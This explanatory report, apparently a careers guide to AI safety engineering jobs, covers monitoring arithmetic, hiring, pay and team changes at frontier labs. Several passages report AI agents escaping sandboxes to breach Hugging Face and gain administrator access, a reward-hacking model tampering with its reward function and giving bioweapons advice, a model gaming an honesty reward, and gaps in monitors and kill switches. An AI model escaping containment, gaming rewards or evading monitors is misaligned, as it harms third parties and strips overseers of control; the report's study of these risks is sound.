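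Engineers can also set the first check to flag more conversations, because a flag now leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Suppose the first check flags 99 of the harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones, about 500,000. If the second check then flags 95% of those harmful conversations and 0.1% of those harmless ones, the result is 94 true alarms and 500 false ones.

| System | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
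|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Strict first check, good second check | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Strict first check, second check with similar mistakes | 90 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Loose first check, good second check | 94 | 500 | 16% |

The best choice depends on how serious the harm is. A company would probably accept ten misses on spam to spare its reviewers, but catching four more cases involving biological weapons is easily worth 400 more false alarms.

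Anthropic's figure of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals in 10 million conversations. If harmful conversations were as rare as in this example, at least 98% of those refusals would be mistakes.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had weeks of warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late May 2026, one of its teams saw that models under test were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet from their sandbox, the isolated environment they ran in. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that turned out to have been triggered by agents using an improvised message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

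The attack happened in July, during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model used only internally. The agents exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure to get online, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company had monitors for misaligned behaviour but wasn't running them on those evaluations.

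Better training might have prevented the attack, since OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Fixing the flaw in May or stopping the evaluation in June might also have prevented it, without any new science. Outsiders know about those earlier decisions mostly from OpenAI. It asked two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

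### Containment and OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI responded with a plan for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release while engineers rebuilt the research environments. They isolated untrusted code more strictly, restricted network access, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent access rights. Many computing jobs remained paused until engineers moved them to upgraded environments. The company acknowledged that this substantial work caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

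By November OpenAI had organised its protections into four layers, as a form of defence-in-depth. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), staff depend mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when they are least sure how a model will behave. Alignment and system-level controls become more important when employees start using the model, and again when the public does, because a model needs more access to be useful. Inside OpenAI that access can include Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

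Containment consists of several barriers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, and a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer. Network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers continuously by having its strongest models try to get through them.

They failed at least once after the rebuilding. On 20 September a model in training reached the internet because of a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. The incident supports OpenAI's decision not to rely on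 sandboxing alone.

### Monitoring agents and stopping them

Like Anthropic's screening of conversations, OpenAI's monitoring of agents starts with checks that use little compute and applies more intensive ones to anything suspicious. Probes first flag worrying patterns in a model's activations, and raise many false alarms by design. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewing model finds a problem, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive jobs, a further automated check compares the transcript with network records to decide whether to alert a person.

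The probes may miss new kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the reviewing model. The most advanced reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go straight to that model, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. That is far more than the 1% for Anthropic's classifiers, probably in part because the later checks read long transcripts.

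When OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitors running, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that nobody outside the company has published a check of this result. The test was also easier than a new incident would be, because the engineers already knew what the agents had done. The September case is better evidence because the monitors caught something their designers hadn't seen.

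An alert is only useful if someone can stop the job. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which stops a research job by cutting off its access to the model. Each job gets an ID when it starts and includes that ID in every request to the model. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and the request fails if a monitor or a researcher has ended the job.

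*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes two sensible design choices. The engineers put the stop mechanism in the software that runs the models because researchers' own code varies and changes often. They also made the system "fail closed", so it refuses all requests if Control Room breaks down. A bug in Control Room could therefore halt research across the company, so its engineers have to care as much about reliability as those who run a payment system.

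Control Room takes up to 35 seconds to stop a job because it briefly stores earlier permissions to handle the number of requests. The delay before those 35 seconds is likely to be longer. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and responders then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the job. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour before the 35 seconds begin. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops follow false alarms.

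OpenAI's September guidelines for safer training would create more work of this kind. They call for alerts that reach an on-call employee and automatically pause the training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can change them, so that investigators can trust them.

### Jobs that deal with agents

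OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* is an engineering job despite its title. The person designs checks on agents' actions, such as review by another agent, and combines them with sandboxes and permission limits. They also work with the Codex engineers to deploy the checks, which brings the job close to product work. The goal is to reduce both the harmful actions that the checks miss and needless blocks, delays and requests for human approval. Needless requests can also make the system less safe, because people who have to approve hundreds of harmless actions may stop reading them.

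Google DeepMind's Loss of Control team, part of Rohin Shah's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, prepares the company to use AI systems that may pursue goals nobody intended. Its engineers build monitors, decide how the company should respond to their alarms, and combine signals about agents' behaviour from across the organisation. The team thinks these controls are valuable while people can still monitor AI effectively, but not a substitute for aligning much more capable systems, according to Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026).

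OpenAI's Preparedness team has a broader research job, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*. The researcher develops new protections against misuse and misalignment, and designs red-teaming pipelines that test the whole safety system.

### Jobs for engineers without a machine-learning background

OpenAI's software engineering job is the best fit among these. Candidates who have run large online services can apply without having deployed a classifier, if they are keen to learn. Anthropic's production Safeguards teams are also worth trying, since several of their April listings suited engineers who build data pipelines.

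OpenAI's agent oversight job suits security engineers who can reason about permissions and isolation. Experience in security or in controlling AI systems is welcome but optional. But the person has to design experiments and build ways to measure whether a protection works. Someone whose security experience is mostly in compliance would probably struggle.

Google DeepMind's mitigations job is harder to judge. Its minimum requirements cover software development but not machine learning, yet the duties include designing ways to train safer behaviour into Gemini, and experience with language models is preferred. A software engineer would have a much better chance after fine-tuning a small open model and measuring the result.

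Safeguards Labs asks for working familiarity with language models but accepts people whose main background is in another field. The team would suit a fraud or security researcher who has led projects from a vague question to a result more than an engineer who prefers a clear specification.

The Loss of Control and Frontier Risk Mitigations jobs are poor first applications for someone new to the field, because both call for previous work on AI risk or safety. Engineers who want to build sandboxes, network barriers or something like Control Room can also search the companies' infrastructure and security openings.

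## Whether engineers hired for safety stay on it

An engineer hired for safety can end up doing other work without a change of title. The work may come to serve the product more than safety, launches may take up the engineer's time, or the company may close or merge the team. OpenAI has closed three teams with some role in safety since 2024. It moved most of the remaining staff to other teams, and outsiders rarely know what they worked on next. Anthropic moved engineers from other work to safety in spring 2026, but only for a few months.

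### Safety work that also improves the product

Research on distant risks is often used in current products. Goldman notes in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that researchers worried about future AGI developed some of the best ways to stop today's chatbots from writing malware or racist abuse. The company benefits from those methods whatever the researchers' motives were.

Reward hacking is a recent example. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which engineers trained a large model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. The model learned to pursue high scores strongly. In cybersecurity simulations it tended to break out of its sandbox, and it would tamper with its own reward function and give bioweapons advice to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave as much in the same simulations. Repairing such environments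 therefore prevents serious harm and improves the product.

A safety engineer's job shifts toward product work when her manager assigns problems by their commercial value. Suppose she has time this month to fix either a fault that makes the model fake test results or one that causes it to learn to hide its reasoning from monitors. Customers notice only the faked results. If her manager always gives her the kind of fault that customers notice, she is becoming a product engineer, even though every task reduces some harm.

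By spring 2026, Anthropic had found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its thinking. The company rebuilt the software to make this less likely, even though few customers would have noticed the fault.

### Launches that take up the time

Safety teams have more launches to handle than they used to. In a July 2026 memo to staff, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had shortened. He said this had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before, according to Zeff's report in Wired.

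The effect on one engineer could be large. Suppose a company hires her to study how to oversee models that don't exist yet, but each launch takes three weeks of her time for tests and repairs. Four launches a year would take 12 of her 48 working weeks, while ten would take 30 and leave her 18 for the research she was hired to do. She would still be doing safety work when she tests a model before release.

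In May 2024, OpenAI chose to put more emphasis on current models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", with less effort on theoretical ways to make future models safe. There is a good argument for this, since OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests missed but that appeared when employees used a model built for long tasks. But a risk that appears only in much more capable models will get less attention if everyone is busy with the next release.

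There is little public evidence that companies send ordinary safety engineers to build product features for a launch, but their managers' moves are easier to follow. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from head of Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. Candela wrote that he had grown disconnected from hands-on work and was "back to building", so some people leave safety work because they want to do something else.

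### Closed and merged teams at OpenAI

OpenAI has usually kept the staff of the teams it closed, apart from those who resigned.

| Team | When it closed | Staff moved | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | About 25 | Other teams, some of them to similar projects |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Unknown | Other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | 7 | Other teams |
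| Preparedness | July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies closing it | Unknown | Existing teams, divided by type of risk |

#### Superalignment

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over four years. Jan Leike led the team until May 2024, at first with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both men left the company that month, and OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was closing the team and reassigning them.

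In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to that share. Executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% a year for three years and 17% in the last. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team which it meant. A small allocation in the first year was therefore consistent with some readings, but OpenAI closed the team within a year, so the team could never receive the rest.

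Leike, who led the team, wrote that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He knew which of the team's requests were refused, but may not have known everything else that needed the same chips. Altman and Brockman thanked him and replied that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model.

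Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported. People familiar with the team's work said Sutskever played no part in directing it after that. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team suffered partly because Sutskever, a co-founder and its most powerful supporter, had lost influence. The other source's account implies that his support hadn't secured enough chips even before then.

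Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said some of the remaining staff moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. He had left before the company closed the team but still had friends working there.

#### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. When it closed in October 2024, its head, Miles Brundage, left to work on AI policy. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* reports that he expected to have more impact outside the company, wanted to be less biased and had done what he set out to do. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage,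 left soon afterwards and cited both the closure and his departure. Closing a team can therefore lead people to leave even when the company meant to keep them.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is weaker evidence about safety engineers. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. A TechCrunch passage quoted on Ftrain describes the team's job as communicating that mission to the public and to employees. But the TechCrunch headline refers to safe and trustworthy AI development, so the team may also have done some technical work.

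Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and then left in July 2026 after almost nine years. According to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026), he had been considering leaving for some time and thought he could work on AI safety from outside a frontier company.

#### The July 2026 merger

OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Chen said the company made the change because faster releases made co-ordination harder and safety staff should influence decisions earlier. Nothing public shows that the reorganization changed what most of the teams' engineers did each day.

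aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, objects that Glaese herself reports to Chen, who runs research. The newsletter considers this structure more important than the number of safety leaders who have left.

A disagreement that summer suggests that responsibility for research can conflict with responsibility for safety. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, worried that METR wouldn't get enough access to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, Glaese wanted to be sure that outsiders couldn't see the company's intellectual property. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry. An executive responsible only for safety might have made the same choice, but would have had less reason to weigh the company's secrets against the investigation.

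The dispute over Preparedness is partly about what counts as closing a team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that both accounts describe the same arrangement, in which separate leaders handle cyber, biological and other risks. In August OpenAI said these leaders all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on recursive self-improvement, a narrower safety subject.

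Spreading safety work across teams may help, because people close to a model can spot and fix problems faster than a separate department that writes reports. But it may leave no single team responsible for warning that a model's combined risks are too great. Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of products, but he had left two years earlier and could no longer see how its teams worked.

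Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the heads of safety and ethics left that summer around the same time as the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer. One insider called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of weak leaders. Because business executives left too, the safety departures alone don't show that OpenAI was pushing safety people out.

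Asked why so many safety researchers had left, though, Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't fit with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

### Transfers and pauses that favoured safety

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. Around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

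Most of the transferred teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, although Anthropic announced the transfer only on 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) nevertheless makes the transfer look like a response to incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July.

The number is large compared with the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai had counted at Anthropic in March. But not all of the engineers became safety engineers. Reliability work keeps services running, and much security and privacy work protects the company and its customers from ordinary attackers. Some of it also prevents harm from AI, for example by making it harder for someone to steal a model or for a model to break out of Anthropic's systems. The transfer also shows how easily a company can reassign engineers when executives agree on a priority,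 which could just as well be a product launch.

Anthropic also held back training several times. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding many disclaimers to win a reward for honesty. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. After the July incidents, it paused its higher-risk training environments and some cybersecurity tests for several weeks.

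OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model in July after the unexpected failures, then restored limited access once it had added new tests and monitoring. In August, it slowed development of its next model because of that model's cyber abilities. The Next Web points out that OpenAI hasn't said who made that decision.

These pauses show that safety concerns can stop work at both companies, but they don't show how much influence safety staff have when executives disagree with them. Anthropic's spring effort is the clearest case of staff influence, because the security team directed the work and could override research. The February decision is also fairly good evidence, since Anthropic acted before any public incident. But three days of training is a small loss, and a model that games its rewards is a worse product, so safety and commercial staff may have wanted the same thing.

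Safety staff didn't always get their way at Anthropic. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors, so faulty environments stayed in training longer. Anthropic itself reported both its successes and its failures, and it hasn't published the arguments behind its decisions.

### How long safety staff stay

Kokotajlo seems to have given the only public count of safety staff leaving. He told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and about 16 remained, a loss of about 47%, mostly within several months. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a co-ordinated protest.

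Kokotajlo's figure is useful but limited. He had left in April, so he must have relied on friends and public announcements for much of the count. He counted people concerned with long-term risk, not all safety staff, and 2024 was an unusually turbulent year at OpenAI. Without a matching figure for other researchers there, we also can't tell how much of the loss was specific to safety.

Some people who leave an AI company keep working on safety elsewhere. After quitting OpenAI, Leike became a co-leader of Alignment Science at Anthropic. Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind says that many of its former members work full-time on safety, including at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The team made this claim while recruiting and gave no numbers, but it suggests that safety engineers who leave can often find similar work at another organization.

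Leaders' careers vary too much to show whether engineers hired for safety tend to stay on it. Candela led Preparedness for about eight months and Scandinaro for about five. Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and stayed for five years, the last two as head of Safety Systems.

A proper measure would track everyone hired into a safety team in a given year and check after one and two years whether they still spent most of their time on safety. It would also separate people who left the company from people who moved to capabilities or product work. Companies could do this from their own records. Outsiders could try using LinkedIn profiles, but a profile that says "member of technical staff" for three years wouldn't show whether the person had changed teams. Until somebody collects the data, an applicant can ask a team how many of the people it hired two years ago are still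 there and what the others do now.

### Limits on publishing and speaking

Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what it considered appropriate to publish. He could observe this directly only until April 2024, and OpenAI has published a lot of safety research since. Even so, engineers who hope to move into research elsewhere have reason to ask who approves papers and how often the company refuses them.

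Contracts can also restrict what people say after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or even mention that the restriction existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned. After Vox exposed the terms, Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision on shares, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company would fix its paperwork.

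In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that the signatories gave few details of the recklessness they alleged, which left readers little to check.

#### The researchers OpenAI fired in 2026

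Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had publicly criticised AI development while working there. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it had suspected of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company says that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it alleges a breach of trust beyond what the researchers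 had disclosed and denies firing them for raising concerns.

The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him saying he was fired over how he communicated with METR. He says nobody told him which messages were the problem or put the reason in writing. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with the outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and had removed company secrets from it. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, and that she had opened one message by mistake and reported it.

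The public can't see what the researchers sent or what OpenAI's investigators found. An independent review of the messages and the investigation file could settle whether there was a serious breach, but it would be harder to establish whether a less critical employee would have kept the job.

The firings may affect people who did nothing similar. The three researchers warned in a letter, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups. Clear rules, like those Anthropic gave its staff for dealing with METR, would reduce that fear. At any company, an engineer who works with outsiders should get written permission and use approved channels.

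#### Whistleblower protection

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. This protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

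An infrastructure engineer who notices a danger may not count as responsible for safety risks, and so may not be protected by the act. Its list of protected reports also leaves out telling a journalist or an outside research group. In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects a wider range of workers and cancels any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, but protection still depends on what they report and to whom. Engineers should take legal advice before they send anything outside the company.

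### Whether safety work inside a company feeds the race

An engineer could stay on safety for ten years and still do harm if her work helps the company build dangerous models sooner. Better alignment makes a model easier to sell, and sales pay for the next one. A well-known safety team may also reassure politicians and recruits who would otherwise object. For example, OpenAI announced its 20% promise to show that it was serious about safety and got the benefit immediately, but the team never received the chips, according to Kahn's sources.

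Kokotajlo partly shares this view. He has called the race to AGI reckless, and he warned the people still at OpenAI that incentives and majority opinion shape what seems reasonable inside a company. He isn't surprised that each company concludes humanity would be better off if it won. But he didn't regret joining, and thought he had learned useful things and probably done some good.

The legal commentary site Lawfare argues that people who fear AI have strong reasons to work inside AI companies, where they have perhaps the best chance of making progress on the problem and are well placed to warn others. Lawfare therefore treated the 2024 resignations from OpenAI as alarming in themselves, since such people would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned safety. This goes too far, because Brundage and Leike both had other places to pursue the same aim. Brundage wanted independence, and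 Leike took a safety job at a rival.

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team gives more practical reasons for working inside the company: access to frontier models, knowledge of how it trained them, and plenty of computing power. The team also thinks Google's reputation makes the company's safety practices more influential with governments. It accepts that many projects need none of these advantages, and it encourages members to advise outside researchers.

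Some protections require inside access. In February, Anthropic noticed reward hacking in the Mythos Preview run and rolled the run back three days, which nobody outside the company could have done.

Some people share the worry about a race but work at frontier companies anyway. Wang thought AI development was moving too fast, and while at OpenAI she signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow it. She guessed that its nearly 1,400 signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies. By contrast, Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the AI researchers who considered the supposed threat to humanity overhyped in 2024. If they are right, faster progress is mostly a benefit, and an engineer has much less reason to avoid these companies.

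The disagreement depends partly on facts that somebody could collect. If a safety method brought a release forward by months and outsiders would have taken years to develop it, the speed-up argument would be stronger. If lawmakers dropped a proposed rule because a company pointed to its safety team, that would support the charge of legitimising the race. The best evidence on the other side would be a case in which safety staff delayed a profitable model against executives' wishes and the company kept to the delay while its rivals released theirs. Outsiders would need records of who asked for a pause, who opposed it and what the company lost by pausing to find such a case, and the companies have published almost none of that.

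## What companies require, how they interview and what they pay

Applicants usually don't need a PhD or a previous job in AI safety. Most jobs require several years of engineering experience, and hands-on work with language models helps with nearly all of them. Base pay in 2026 started at about $174,000 at Google DeepMind and reached $500,000 for many safety jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. All three companies interview in several rounds, and coding agents are changing what those interviews test.

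### Requirements in 2026 advertisements

Google states minimum qualifications, so an applicant who lacks one will probably fail the first screening. Anthropic and OpenAI describe people who "may be a good fit" or "might thrive", which leaves more room for applicants who don't match the whole description. Anthropic tells applicants for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* that they don't need every listed skill or any formal credential, though it requires at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. For *Researcher, Alignment Science*, OpenAI looks for people who have trained or debugged large models themselves and have a strong record in technical problem solving, such as in programming competitions or maths contests. It doesn't specify a degree or years of experience.

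How much machine learning an applicant needs to know depends on the work. Python and TypeScript are enough for Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), but its *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* requires a working knowledge of language models. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Safety Oversight, DeepMind* (2026) requires experience with language models because the team searches live traffic for misuse and misbehaviour. Anthropic hires alignment engineers in London on nearly the same terms as in San Francisco, according to a copy of its *Research Engineer / Scientist* listing.

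The table gives the month where the advertisement or a copy of it has one. All the dates are in 2026.

| Job | Degree | Years of experience | Machine learning | Earlier safety work | Location | Visa sponsorship | Base pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment (June) | Bachelor's or equivalent | Depends on level | Some AI research | Some familiarity | San Francisco | Yes, with exceptions | $350,000–500,000 |
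| Anthropic, alignment, London | Bachelor's or equivalent | No number | Some AI research | Some familiarity | London | No mention | £260,000–370,000 |
| Anthropic, Safeguards Labs | Bachelor's or equivalent | Depends on level | Working knowledge of language models | No | San Francisco or New York | Yes, with exceptions | $350,000–850,000 |
| Anthropic, Safeguards software (July) | Bachelor's or equivalent | 8+ preferred | No | Helpful | San Francisco | Yes, with exceptions | $320,000–485,000 |
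| OpenAI, misalignment (April) | Optional | 4+ | Fluency | Yes, or security research | San Francisco | No mention | $295,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI, agent safety training (September) | No mention | No number | Strong | No | San Francisco | No mention | $380,000–500,000 |
| OpenAI, frontier risk mitigations | Yes | 4+ in research engineering | Large AI systems | 2+ years | San Francisco | No mention | $295,000–445,000 |
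| OpenAI, alignment science | No mention | No number | Strong, hands-on | No | San Francisco, rarely remote | No mention | $250,000–445,000 |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety (August) | Bachelor's or equivalent | 3 | Preferred | Preferred | San Francisco, Mountain View or New York | No mention | $174,000–253,000 |
| Google DeepMind, loss of control (April) | Bachelor's or equivalent | 5 | Work in a frontier AI setting | Yes, on model risk | San Francisco or London | No mention | $174,000–252,000 |
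| Google DeepMind, safety oversight (July) | Bachelor's or equivalent | 3 | Language models | No | London | No mention | No mention |

Google DeepMind's minimum experience requirement varies between safety teams in the same London office. It was five years for a safety mitigations job in April and eight for *Research Engineer, Responsibility Engineering, DeepMind* (2026) in May.

Visa sponsorship is worth asking about on the first call with a recruiter. Anthropic sponsors visas and green cards for eligible roles and retains an immigration lawyer, but warns that it can't successfully sponsor every role or candidate. An advertisement for Google DeepMind's risk assessment team offered immigration support "depending on eligibility". OpenAI offers relocation assistance for several jobs but doesn't mention visas, though it may still sponsor them.

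Few of these jobs can be done entirely from home. Anthropic expects staff to be in an office at least a quarter of the time, and some who live far away come in for one week a month. OpenAI's agent safety engineers work in the office three days a week.

### Comparing the pay

Google DeepMind's bonus only partly offsets its lower base pay. It advertises a target bonus of 15%, which would raise the top of its AGI safety range from $253,000 to about $291,000. That is still below the $295,000 at the bottom of OpenAI's range for misalignment researchers.

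Equity could change the comparison, but none of these advertisements gives an amount. Alphabet's shares trade publicly, so a Google DeepMind engineer can look up a grant's value and sell the shares once she owns them. The value of a grant at Anthropic or OpenAI is harder to judge and could rise or fall much further. Applicants with more than one offer can compare them better by asking each company for the number of shares, the price it used to value them and the date they can first sell.

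OpenAI doesn't pay more for jobs that ask for more safety experience. Its agent safety job requires none and starts at $380,000, while its frontier risk mitigations job asks for at least two years and starts at $295,000. Much of the difference is probably because agent safety engineers train frontier models, and capabilities teams also compete for people with that skill.

In 2025, Anthropic's pay range for alignment engineers was $280,000 to $625,000, according to the careers site Taro. By June 2026, it had narrowed to about $350,000 to $500,000. Anthropic may now advertise its most senior jobs separately, so the lower maximum doesn't necessarily mean it cut pay.

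### Who actually gets hired

None of the three companies publishes data on the people it hires for safety jobs. Anthropic comes closest, reporting that about half of its technical staff had no prior machine-learning experience and about half have PhDs. These may be largely the same people, such as physicists who moved into AI, or largely different people, so the share with neither a PhD nor prior machine-learning experience could be anywhere from almost nothing to half. The figures also include people who joined years ago, when Anthropic may have hired differently.

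Recent job titles suggest that Anthropic is looking for senior engineers. In January 2026 it advertised a job titled *Software Engineer, Safeguards*. By July the listing with the same job number was titled "Staff+ Software Engineer, Safeguards" and included a preference for at least eight years of experience. "Staff" usually means a rank above senior engineer. Two other July listings, Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Engineer, Safeguards Evals* (2026) and *Staff+ Software Engineer, Safeguards Review Tooling* (2026), were also for "Staff+" engineers. An earlier Safeguards infrastructure job, copied on WeAreDevelopers, was open to people with as few as four years of experience.

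Anthropic offers no internships, and the lowest experience requirement in the table is three years. Companies sometimes hire people with less experience than they advertised for, so a few listings can't establish whom Anthropic hired. Still, new graduates have few direct routes into these jobs, so many try a fellowship first.

OpenAI says it welcomes applicants for its agent safety job who only recently decided that safety matters. But it also wants "strong intuition for modern frontier-model research", which few people have unless they have already worked on large models, so the invitation mostly suits capabilities engineers who want to move into safety.

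Some jobs on Rohin Shah's AGI safety team at Google DeepMind depend more on engineering than on research experience. The team also looks for people who think that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's survival, though its members disagree about the details and the best plan.

### From application to offer

#### The application

Shah's team, which described its process in July 2026, strongly encourages applicants to attach a short note, with one paragraph on why they would be good at the job and another on why they want it. A person reads every note, and the team prefers blunt language and real reasons to corporate phrases. The note matters most for people whose earlier jobs were unrelated to extreme risks from AI, because their CVs can't show why they want to change direction.

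Anthropic also weighs applicants' motivation. On the Safeguards Labs form, it asks why they want to work there and suggests an answer of 200 to 400 words. It wants applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their CVs. On the alignment form, applicants select the teams that interest them. Anthropic won't proceed if none of those teams is hiring, so it makes sense to select every team one would be happy to join.

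OpenAI takes about a week to review a CV, according to its *Interview guide*. It also employs "sourcers" to find people who haven't applied. One of them explained on the OpenAI Forum that sourcers follow who is joining which company and who is working on promising ideas, then guide candidates through a first call and a technical screen. Public work can therefore lead to an interview without an application.

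#### First tests

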